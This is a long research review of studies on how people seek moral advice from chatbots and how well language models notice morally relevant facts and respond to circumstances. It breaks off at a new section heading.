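Zheng, Law and colleagues' *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026) found that more religious Americans reported asking chatbots for moral advice more often. This may seem surprising, since the Vatican has warned against putting artefacts in God's place and a Catholic website withdrew the title of priest from its chatbot within two days of launching it. In two surveys with 695 people in total, how often people prayed and attended services correlated with how often they asked a chatbot for moral advice (0.31 and 0.33). The correlation was modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation, but it remained after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics.

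Religious participants also sought more moral advice from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. This habit statistically accounted for about 70% of the link in one survey and 45% in the other. A tendency to see chatbots as moral authorities accounted for a little over 20% in both. Belief in objective moral truth explained almost none of the link, although Zheng and colleagues had thought that people who believe in such truth might care less about who delivers it.

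These correlations come from single surveys, and they concern asking for advice, not following it. The questions about prayer, religious services and every source of advice used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", so people who tend to choose high numbers would appear both more religious and more likely to ask chatbots for advice. The correlations were lower, at 0.21 and 0.27, when people rated how religious they were, so the shared scale may explain part of the link but probably not all of it.

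*God or the machine* (2026), however, reports surveys of 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans in which more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes experiments that suggest the opposite, but they concerned recommendations for things like financial products and dental treatments. These findings are compatible, because a person can fear what AI is doing to the world and still ask a chatbot whether to forgive a brother. Similarly, people who say they would choose a human adviser often find the AI's advice more useful.

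### How much is the label and how much the content

In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, people who had not yet read any advice could judge it only by its label, and they chose the human expert nearly three-quarters of the time. An AI label may put people off because they expect the advice to be poor, or because they object to getting moral advice from a machine, however good it is. Reading the advice should reduce the first concern but not the second.

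The label's remaining effect on perceived usefulness was small, about 7 percentage points. Some of that may be reasonable caution, since a reader might expect a professional philosopher to have noticed something the reader missed. The studies show no clear penalty for AI advice in whether people changed their decisions, though individually they are too imprecise to rule out a small one. Most of the resistance to AI advice therefore seems to be about the content people expect, and it weakens when the content is better than they feared.

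People could still want a human adviser more than it appears from these numbers, because Meincke and colleagues did not ask those who had read both answers whose advice they would now prefer. None of these experiments tested the objection of Bigman and Gray's participants, who did not want a machine to make the decision even when it decided well.

If people mainly fear that AI moral advice will be bad, it matters whether they are right, but their reactions to the advice are a poor way to find out. Participants trusted a chatbot that mostly agreed with them, and they changed their views as much after reading a restatement of the dilemma as after reading an argument. They may well not notice when an AI has overlooked the one fact that should have changed its verdict.

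## Whether AI can pick out the morally relevant facts

An adviser has to notice a fact before weighing it. Someone who understands how self-defence bears on a shooting will still misjudge a farmer who shot a stranger if they miss the sentence in which the stranger raises a rifle. Moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out such facts, therefore limits how good a moral judgment can be. Most tests of AI systems barely measure this ability, because the people who wrote the test cases had already picked out the relevant facts.

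### What a tidy vignette gives away

In one published vignette, a technology reviewer called Emma receives a product that she finds "subpar and potentially harmful to users". The vignette ends by asking whether she should criticise it publicly, which might damage the company's reputation, or keep quiet to protect her relationship with the company. Almost every phrase is a moral consideration, and the question sets these considerations against each other, so a program could produce a respectable list of relevant features by copying the text.

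Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that cases like Emma's may make LLMs look better at moral reasoning than they are. An extended version of the paper (2025) lists five ways in which writers of such cases highlight what matters. They keep only the details with obvious moral import, describe them with loaded verbs such as "steal", frame the case as an explicit dilemma, and leave out distractions such as the weather. They also benefit from the conversational convention that people mention things because they matter.

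The group's own vignettes are messier. In one, a pregnant teacher called Priya is leaving a friend's house after a fishing trip when she sees the friend's daughter, who recently got her driving licence, take a corner much too fast. A dog barks. The road is narrow, with trees and parked cars, and the daughter's car never comes near Priya. Priya has to decide whether to tell her friend. The new licence and the narrow road clearly matter, and the dog and the fishing do not. The pregnancy is the kind of fact that holists have in mind. It would matter if the car had nearly hit her, so a reader has to put several facts together to discard it.

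### Six models, lay people and philosophers

In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues gave 12 published vignettes to six LLMs. Each model listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each one mattered, reached an overall conclusion and said what further information would help. Members of the public did the same tasks. 590 online raters then read the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each task.

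The researchers converted these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same logistic formula as a simple preference model. If lay people's score is 0, a system with a score of β should beat them with this probability:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

A score of 0.33 therefore means winning about 58% of comparisons with lay people. The second experiment used 586 raters and 12 new vignettes like Priya's, and added answers from professional moral philosophers.

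| System | Published vignettes | New vignettes with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
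| Philosophers | Not included | No significant difference |

*Scores for identifying morally relevant features, relative to lay people, in the experiments by Kilov and colleagues. Percentages show how often each system should win against lay people, calculated from the scores.*

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than lay people at any of the five tasks. On the new vignettes, three models did worse at identifying relevant features, and two of those (Claude and Gemini) also did worse at weighting them. None did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. One would expect this if the models could reason adequately about the facts they identified but were less good at identifying them.

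Kilov and colleagues call the change a "striking reversal", which seems too strong. Claude, the worst affected, should still win about four comparisons in ten. Three of the six models were not significantly worse than lay people, and 12 cases is a small sample. The new vignettes contained irrelevant details, but they also used less loaded language than the old ones and could not have been in the models' training data. The published ones might have been, so a model that did well on Emma's case may have seen it before.

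The human answers also set a higher standard than "lay people" suggests. For each vignette, the researchers collected about five answers from the public and kept the best one, judged partly by how persuasive its moral justifications were, but they used each model's first answer. A model that lost this comparison therefore didn't necessarily do worse than a typical person would. The researchers chose answers this way in both experiments, so the method cannot easily explain why the models' results got worse.

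The philosophers' failure to stand out is also hard to interpret, because the raters were members of the public, who may not reward what philosophers do well. The raters also did not agree very closely. On average, about 73% of them preferred the same answer. Random guessing would give a little over 60%, because one answer usually gets more votes by chance. Developers have since replaced all six models.

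### Adding noise to a thousand cases

By July 2026 much the same group had built a larger test and reached a more optimistic conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) compared each model with itself, on the principle that adding a morally irrelevant detail to a case should not change which features the model identifies as relevant. This avoided the need for human answers, which are expensive and which survey participants increasingly get from chatbots. It also avoided using an LLM to mark the answers, which an LLM could do reliably only if it already had the ability being tested.

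Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, contains 1,000 vignettes written by GPT-5.4. The vignettes cover five kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in settings that range from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. The researchers added three kinds of noise:

- a short emotional or neutral story before the vignette, from a set that Shaw and colleagues had used to shift LLMs' verdicts;
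- irrelevant details inside the vignette, including facts that would matter in a different case;
- an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot, placed before the vignette.

Two experts checked 30 of the vignettes with added details and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

Eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without noise. To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that converts each phrase into 4,096 numbers, giving similar numbers to phrases with similar meanings. They scored each pair of phrases by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. They then matched each feature on one list to the closest feature on the other and averaged the scores of these matches.

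Even lists for two unrelated cases score well above zero, because moral considerations tend to sound alike. To find each model's floor, the researchers compared its lists for 500 random pairs of unrelated vignettes. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. With noise added to the same case, the models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, and every model scored well above its floor with every kind of noise. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below 0.61 under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

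This is a fairer test of noise than the earlier experiments, because only the noise changes between the two versions of a case. But the floor is a lenient standard, since a model passes if its two lists are more alike than lists about different situations. A stricter test would compare the model's two lists with two sets of answers to the same clean case, which would show how much the lists vary even without added noise.

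An average can also hide the loss of a single important fact. Suppose a model lists eight features of the farmer's case, and the noise makes it leave out the rifle. If the other seven features still have matches of 0.9 and the rifle's best match is 0.6, the average is (7 × 0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 8 = 0.86, as high as the best average in the study. Noise significantly changed the number of features listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think the models were mostly dividing up the same content differently, but acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to show real changes.

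### What stability can show

A model that always overlooks the same relevant fact will get a high score for stability. If it never considers whether the farmer could have called out before firing, adding a barking dog to the case will not make its answer any worse. We can conclude that a model picks out the right features in noisy cases only if we assume that it did so in clean ones. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and rely on earlier comparisons with people to support it.

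They also warn that a model could score well by giving the same vague list every time, with items such as "fairness" and "possible harm". Their floor partly rules this out, because such a model would give nearly identical answers to unrelated cases, which would push its floor up to its score. The gap between scores and floors shows that these models' lists depend on the case, but not that the lists are complete.

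Comparing models with experts gives better evidence on completeness. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how well somebody reasons about 1,000 moral cases. Models' free-form answers did not score especially well against these criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) instead asked models to write their own criteria for 100 of the cases. Another LLM then checked how much of the experts' content the models had covered.

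GPT-5.4 covered 88% of it, Claude Opus 4.6 89% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84%. In free-form answers to the same cases, the three models had scored only 68 to 72%, so they could evidently identify considerations that they left out when simply discussing a case. Because *MoReBench*'s cases are carefully written, these results support the assumption about clean cases fairly directly, at least for models like these.

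However, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, also covered 81%. Either the relevant features of these cases are easy to spot, or generic points earned credit on the check. Zhu and Lazar argue that the free-form scores were low partly because many of the experts' criteria were too specific. When LLMs rewrote 44% of the criteria in more general terms, the average score rose from 71% to 89%. General criteria may be fairer to answers that take a different approach from the expert's, but they are also easier to meet with an answer that ignores the particulars of the case.

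The points found only in the models' criteria were often about method, such as separating facts from assumptions, while those found only in the experts' criteria were more often about specific consequences, such as an act's effect on somebody's career or reputation. This gives some support to people who think that machines miss the particulars, although the models did not ignore consequences.

A user who asks a chatbot what to do gets an answer closer to the free-form one than to the list. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related problem in a different task, where models identified too little of the moral content in texts unless instructed to find more. It may therefore be worth asking a chatbot to list everything that might matter before it gives a verdict.

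### Graff's argument that machines cannot learn what to notice

Some philosophers doubt that good test results could ever show that a machine has moral sensitivity. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) describes moral sensitivity as a practical skill, closer to playing jazz than to knowing a theory, and argues that neither of the two main ways of building a moral machine is likely to produce it in full.

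The first way is to program rules of the form "if these features are present, do this". Graff imagines a healthcare robot whose elderly patient refuses to take his medicine. Whether the robot should alert his family depends on many things, including whether he can still make his own decisions and whether his family is overbearing. A programmer could add the condition that the family must be "appropriately concerned", but would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show in many ways, such as their tone of voice and how often they visit. Graff's argument depends only on the claim that no finite set of rules covers every relevant feature, not on Dancy's claim that moral thought can do without principles.

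The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the harm this rigidity can do. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, mostly because of innocent administrative mistakes. Several politicians and journalists blamed this partly on officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left them too little freedom to consider individual cases.

The second way is to let a machine learn from examples. Graff relies here on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that any finite set of examples can be continued in indefinitely many ways. People usually continue them in the same way because they share what he called a *form of life*, which on Graff's reading includes human biology and upbringing. A child who hears "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" can draw on their own feelings, while a machine that receives only the label "wrong"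 has much less to learn from.

Suppose the robot's patient must avoid gluten, and the robot learns from examples to intervene when he orders bread. A human carer would understand that the point is to prevent harm. The robot may have learned only to react to anything that looks like bread, so when gluten-free bread goes on sale, it stops him from buying that too. Graff compares this to image-recognition programs that recognize a panda but call it a gibbon after changes to the image too small for a person to notice. Graff allows that a learning machine might behave as well as a good person, but argues that we could not reliably know this in advance, even from its past record.

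The case against fixed rules still looks sound, and the 2026 results do not bear on it, because LLMs do not work by fixed rules. The case against learning from examples applies less well to LLMs than to the machines Graff describes. An LLM's training text is full of people explaining, excusing and rebuking one another, which is far more informative than a label. A user can also tell a chatbot that the bread is gluten-free and why that matters. The chatbot has also learned from a great deal of what people have written about their bodies and childhoods, though it has neither.

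The MORPH-1K results are also evidence, though limited, against the expectation that small, irrelevant changes will cause a learning system to make mistakes. Researchers chose the changes to the panda specifically to fool the program, while MORPH-1K's distractions were not designed against any particular model. The bread example also differs because its new fact *should* change what the robot does, so a machine that ignored every irrelevant detail could still get that case wrong.

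Graff's strongest point is that good reasons may be weaker evidence of understanding in an LLM than in a person. When people give good reasons for what they did, we take this as a sign that they understand and will probably act well next time. An LLM may have learned to give good reasons that have little influence on its choices. Julia Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as imitating the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. Stability under noise is some evidence against a mere facsimile, since an imitation might be expected to give different judgments when the wording changes. It is not conclusive, because a good enough imitation would also be stable.

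### Noticing without a written description

Graff also points out that we learn about real situations through sight, sound and shared memories, which are much harder to put into training data than a paragraph of text. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested part of this with 190 short first-person video clips. They gave 12 models still images covering about five seconds of each clip. In the fullest version of the task, the models had to propose reasonable next actions, list the visible facts and explain how the facts supported the actions. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched human annotations.

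The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 0.42 for facts, 0.37 for actions and 0.38 for connecting the two. In one clip, the person wearing the camera picks up a shuttlecock and holds it out to a nearby player. A smaller model suggested serving it over the net. It recognised the badminton game but missed what was going on between the two people, which is the kind of mistake Graff would predict.

A score well below one doesn't necessarily mean a model's suggestions were poor, because the annotations did not include every reasonable action. When three people each named a single action for 30 of the clips, their average match with the annotations was 0.26. The models scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on a similar measure across all the clips. Li and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled comparison. It doesn't show that the models pick out more than people do, but it gives no support to the idea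 that people have a large advantage.

### Facts that nobody stated

In all of these tests, the researchers assumed that the model had been given the important facts, but often it hasn't. The short vignette about the farmer, for example, does not mention whether the stranger was armed. A model that ignores a rifle mentioned in the text has failed to notice something, but even a sensitive model can't notice a rifle that the text leaves out. In that case, the model should either ask whether the stranger was armed or say how its verdict depends on the answer.

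People who complain that a machine does not understand their situation may be describing either problem. A close friend would often give better advice than a chatbot simply because the friend has met the people involved. The user could remove some of this information advantage by writing a longer message, but may not know which facts to include. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people who represent themselves in court may leave out a decisive fact because they do not realise it matters legally. The same can happen with a moral question, especially when the fact is embarrassing.

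LLMs are fairly good at identifying missing information when asked. In the study by Kilov and colleagues, raters judged four of the six models better than lay people at identifying further information that might be relevant on the published vignettes. On the new vignettes, Gemini 1.5 Flash still did better than lay people at this, though it was worse at identifying the relevant facts already in the text.

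AI models are much less likely to ask for clarification on their own initiative than to recognise ambiguity when asked about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models factual questions, many of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones, although they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Supplying relevant documents made them ask even less.

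These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the questions were not about morality. Guessing without saying so could easily do more damage in moral advice. Someone who wanted the 1982 film will probably realise that they have been given the wrong actress, but a person who is told they did nothing wrong may never find out that the chatbot assumed the other person had consented.

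Other findings also suggest that LLMs often go ahead without asking for missing facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites an experiment in which LLMs filled in missing details without saying so and went ahead 41% of the time. It also cites research in which training models to reason at length made them worse at declining to answer when they should. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLMs choosing between two patients rarely expressed indecision, even when they could opt to toss a coin, and that people expressed it more often. A model that hardly ever hesitates is unlikely to stop and ask for more facts, though indecision does not always come from missing facts, since a person can know everything about two patients and still be torn.

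Guessing is riskier when an AI system acts on its conclusions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, includes instructions that leave out something essential, such as which patient the user means. The system must ask before doing anything consequential, and it fails if it picks a patient and only mentions its doubts afterwards.

Researchers can train a system to ask about morally relevant facts. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, 2022) describes a program that learned to ask questions about moral situations. If told that someone had lied to a friend, it might ask why. During training, the program generated different answers to each possible question and received a higher reward the more the moral verdict differed between them. Human evaluators found its questions more relevant and informative than those of competing systems. In the farmer's case, a program like this should ask whether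 the stranger was armed rather than what colour the barn was.

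## How circumstances change AI verdicts, compared with human ones

Once a system has the information that the stranger was armed, it still has to use it. Its verdict on the farmer should change when a relevant circumstance like this one changes, and stay the same when somebody adds that the barn is red. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A program that always supports the farmer ignores the colour of the barn but also the rifle, while one that changes its verdict with every new detail responds to both. Most studies test only one of the two requirements, so we have to read their results together.

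### Adding a circumstance that matters

Sauter and Schirmer tested whether verdicts change when they should. They took 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not kill", and had GPT-4o add circumstances where appropriate. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One version adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with "your family".

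Their measure, the *contextual preference shift*, compares how likely a model is to break the rule in the two versions:

contextual preference shift = P(rule-breaking choice with the added circumstance) − P(rule-breaking choice without it)

The researchers estimated each probability by asking the model 60 times, using three wordings of the question and both orders of the answer options. Suppose a model chooses to kill the gang leader in 18 of 60 answers about the hostages and in 27 of 60 about the family. The probabilities are 0.30 and 0.45, so the shift is 15 percentage points.

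Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 points. Stated consequences had the largest average effect, followed by emotion and then relationships. Models that initially rarely broke rules shifted about as much as the others. The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to shift less than their predecessors. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering made little difference.

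For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, each seeing only one version of any dilemma.

| Added circumstance | People | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated consequences | 0.083 | 0.053 | 0.175 |
| Vivid suffering | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Close relationship | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.061 |

*Average contextual preference shifts for people and two of the 22 models tested by Sauter and Schirmer. The models answered many more dilemmas than the people did.*

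People seem to have responded most to relationships and least to consequences, the reverse of the usual order for models. But the evidence for the human ranking is weak, because the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.19 for relationships and from 0.04 to 0.13 for consequences, ranges that mostly overlap. The participants were also mainly young Europeans, and the researchers had told them to go with their first intuition. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this favoured emotion and family over calculation.

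People and models differed more in some dilemmas than in others. In one about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, stating the harm a ban would prevent changed people's choices moderately but completely reversed some models' choices. When a dilemma included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, the added circumstances changed people's choices a lot but barely changed the models'. The researchers think that training models to follow instructions may have taught them to treat an order as final.

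All of the added circumstances favoured breaking the rule, so a model that became more permissive as a case got longer would look sensitive to context. The study did not include irrelevant additions to rule this out. Length could not explain the effect of relationships, though, because those versions were hardly any longer.

### Agreeing about a case but not about a change

Most comparisons between AI and people measure agreement on fixed cases, which can be a poor guide to whether they respond to circumstances in the same way. Suppose 50% of people would break a rule to help a stranger, and 70% would do so for a brother. A model that would break the rule 50% of the time in both cases matches people on the stranger, but its answer doesn't change with the relationship. A second model that goes from 10% to 30% disagrees with people in both cases, but the relationship changes its answer by the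 same 20 percentage points as it changes theirs.

In Sauter and Schirmer's study, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small model, matched the human preference in only 35% of the 20 original dilemmas. But consequences and suffering tended to shift its verdicts most in the dilemmas where they shifted people's most, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.61. GPT-5.1 matched people in 45% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts were almost unrelated to theirs. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only six of the study's 66 correlations do. The evidence that any particular model shifts as people do is therefore weak.

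Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 one-sentence descriptions of good and bad behaviour and altered the meaning of each by changing a few words, or even one letter. "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him". Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered sentences from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

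GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original sentences and 0.53 on the altered ones. People's average rating of cutting off the beard rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the model's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of campaigning to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved when the prisoners were *rightfully* convicted (−1.35), but the model gave both high ratings. Across all 30 sentences, the changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The largest shift for any model was 1.25 points, from Centaur, which its developers had trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

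Schröder and colleagues conclude that LLMs respond to how similar two sentences look more than to what they mean. That goes a little too far even for these models. GPT-4o-mini's rating of someone setting traps rose by 2.4 points when the victims changed from stray cats to rats, although people's rose by 4.0. Some of the change in people's ratings may also have come from confusion. Several altered sentences were absurd, including one about closing a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in, and people disagreed more about the altered sentences than about the originals. Confused participants tend to pull a sentence's average rating toward zero. But confusion can't explain the result for the prisoners, whose altered sentence makes sense. The four models were old or small even when the study appeared, and newer ones may well do better. The study shows most clearly that a model can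 agree almost perfectly with people on familiar cases and still miss a change that reverses most people's verdict.

### Changing a model's sensitivity from the inside

Developers can also adjust how much circumstances affect a model's choices. An LLM internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Sauter and Schirmer recorded these for each dilemma with and without an added circumstance, and subtracted one set from the other. They averaged the differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the circumstance had changed the model's choice. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space that roughly represents "this kind of circumstance is present". They then added a multiple of this direction to the model's activations as it processed new dilemmas, a technique called *activation steering*.

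Steering worked in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the one small model tested. Without steering, stating the consequences raised the probability of rule-breaking by about 0.09. Each unit of steering changed this effect by about 0.022, so stating the consequences raised the probability by about 0.20 at the strongest positive setting (5) and lowered it by about 0.02 at the strongest negative setting (−5). Steering lowered the model's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning by 1 to 3 percentage points.

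Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need low sensitivity to circumstances and a personal assistant more. In a control test, they added the "consequences" direction at full strength to dilemmas that stated no consequences, and rule-breaking still rose by about 0.12. A model can evidently behave as if it had taken a circumstance into account when there was none, so a shift of the right size isn't enough to show that a model has understood why a circumstance matters.

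### Adding a story that does not matter

Shaw and colleagues tested the other requirement, that verdicts stay the same when irrelevant details change. They put short, irrelevant stories before moral cases, usually followed by the word "Later". In an unpleasant story, a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. In a neutral one, you brush the hairspray out of your hair after a party, and in a pleasant one, you read the newspaper over breakfast.

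The cases came from three collections. MoralChoice, which also supplied Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, includes both hard cases and cases where one action is obviously better. Norm Bank contains everyday situations to judge as good, acceptable or wrong. The third collection comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame.

| Model | Clear dilemmas | Hard dilemmas | Norm Bank ("wrong") | Reddit (narrator at fault) |
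|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 (2) | 16 (15) | 48 (29) | 23 (20) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31 (22) | 16 (15) | 33 (13) | 8 (6) |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 (2) | 20 (20) | 27 (18) | 28 (22) |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 (0) | 11 (10) | 35 (23) | 9 (2) |

*Average change in a model's probability of giving an answer, in percentage points and ignoring direction, after an unpleasant story. Figures after a neutral story are in brackets. From Shaw and colleagues.*

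Most of the tested models were very small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-4.1 was the only large model in the main tests, and its verdicts on clear dilemmas hardly changed. But its probability of calling a Norm Bank situation wrong rose from 55% to 87% after an unpleasant story. Gemma's rose from 51% to nearly 100%.

Neutral stories often had nearly as large an effect as emotional ones, although Shaw and colleagues emphasise the stories' emotional tone. In the clear dilemmas, Llama chose the better action 96% of the time with no story, 75% after a neutral one and 66% after an unpleasant one. Adding a story of any kind therefore accounted for roughly 70% of the fall seen with unpleasant stories.

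The Norm Bank figures may also exaggerate the problem. For that collection, the researchers put the story in the system prompt, where developers normally tell a model what role to play. If the system prompt says that a drunk has just grabbed the model, the model may treat this as an instruction to answer like somebody in a bad mood. Qwen's written reasoning on a MoralChoice case gives this explanation some support, because it mentions that the earlier experience might have put the user in "a bad mood" and discusses how that could affect their decision. Predicting what an irritated person would do is a different task from judging what is right, and text written by people contains many examples a model could learn it from.

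Larger models' verdicts were not reliably more stable. An unpleasant story shifted the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen by 1.5 points on the clear dilemmas, compared with 5 for the small version, but it shifted those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma by 11 points, compared with 3 for the small Gemma. Telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context did not consistently help, and neither did letting Qwen reason first. Kilov and colleagues later used the same stories with newer models and found that the models' lists of relevant features stayed fairly stable. However, the researchers did not test verdicts, and a model could list the same considerations but weigh them differently.

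On the hard dilemmas in Shaw and colleagues' study, an irrelevant story changed GPT-4.1's probability of choosing the first action by about 11 points, as much as a relevant circumstance typically changed a model's probability in Sauter and Schirmer's study. But the 11 points counts changes in either direction, and these mostly cancelled out across dilemmas, so GPT-4.1's average probability fell only from 68% to 66%. The changes in Sauter and Schirmer's study didn't cancel out, because relevant circumstances pushed models fairly consistently toward breaking the rule. Models therefore seem to treat relevant circumstances differently from irrelevant text. In a single hard case, though, an irrelevant story could shift a model's probability as much as a relevant circumstance, such as the person in trouble being the user's brother.

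### The same quarrel told differently

People asking for advice tell their stories in different ways. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had an AI rewrite 2,939 accounts of quarrels from Reddit, keeping the conflict in each the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, both or neither.

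Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since the models gave a different verdict 4 to 13% of the time when given the same text again. Retelling the quarrel in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Verdicts changed most often in cases where the model had originally blamed nobody.

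It is partly reasonable for a verdict to change with the narrator, even if the change seems irrelevant. "I only raised my voice once" is one side's account, and a careful reader might discount it. The same claim from a neutral narrator is closer to an established fact. Other additions were more like evidence. When narrators admitted that they had reacted this way before, the models blamed them more, as most people probably would. The models also often blamed narrators more when they protested their innocence.

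How the question was asked mattered most. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a smaller sample to compare ways of asking, such as requesting the explanation before the verdict, moving the instructions to the system prompt, or letting the model reply freely without instructions. A model gave the same verdict all three ways in only 35.7% of cases. That figure overstates the problem somewhat. The sample included equal numbers of each verdict, so it probably had far more "nobody is to blame" cases, where verdicts change easily, than the forum does. Another AI also had to convert the free replies into verdicts, a task on which two human checkers agreed only 66% of the time. But even between the structured formats, agreement was only 67.6%.

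Van Nuenen and Sachdeva worry that outcomes will depend on how well people present themselves. Human advisers have this weakness too, and the study did not test whether people's verdicts would have changed less than the AI's. Human verdicts also depend on whether the question is about blame or permissibility, and on the order of the cases. A chatbot is unusual because a developer can choose the format for millions of users who never see it.

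### Two patients and one kidney

Circumstances can also conflict, and then a verdict depends on how much weight each one gets. Dickerson and colleagues asked nine LLMs, released in 2024 and early 2025, which of two patients should get a kidney, and compared the models' choices with those people had made in earlier experiments.

When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly sided with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed with people less consistently about dependents. People favoured the patient with more family members to support, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. Some other models considered dependents when nothing else differed, but departed from the human choice when age or drinking differed too. The researchers suggest that people think about what will happen to the family, and that some models give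 this less weight.

People and models differed more when the researchers varied age, drinking and general health together. The 289 people tended to put age first, but they might still choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Many models put drinking first. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Dickerson and colleagues describe this as fixating on a single factor.

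This rigidity looks like the insensitivity to context that people complain about, but it could arise without a failure to understand how reasons interact. A simple preference model with fixed weights can reproduce either pattern. Suppose youth is worth 3 points, light drinking 2 and good health 2. A healthy, light-drinking older patient then outscores a younger patient with neither advantage by 4 to 3, as people's choices sometimes suggest. If youth is worth 5 points instead, the older patient can never win. On this reading, the models used the same facts as people but gave one of them too much weight.

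When choosing which patient should get a transplant, the models differed most from people in cases where people disagreed with each other. If one patient was better in every respect, people and models nearly always chose that patient. In contested cases, models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list and to obesity. For the models, often no other factor, including having young children at home, could make up for a record of serious crime.

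The models' choices were also more uniform than people's. In the first experiment, 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6% of a model's when the researchers asked it the same questions repeatedly. People with firm opinions can disagree with each other, so this does not show that individual people are unsure. Offering a coin toss is a better test, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the least decisive model, chose it much less often than people did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference, so the models were not simply reluctant to gamble with a life.

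Training four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people made them better at predicting the same people's other choices. When tossing a coin was an option, the best of them, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 45% to 66% accuracy. The models also began to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came where people had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people had tossed one.

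It is unclear whether a model should hesitate as often as people do. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that people may choose the coin because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. That is understandable in a person, but it doesn't give an adviser a reason to withhold a recommendation. Hesitation is more useful when it shows the user that reasonable people disagree, though a model could also say so directly.

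### Whether models should favour a user's family

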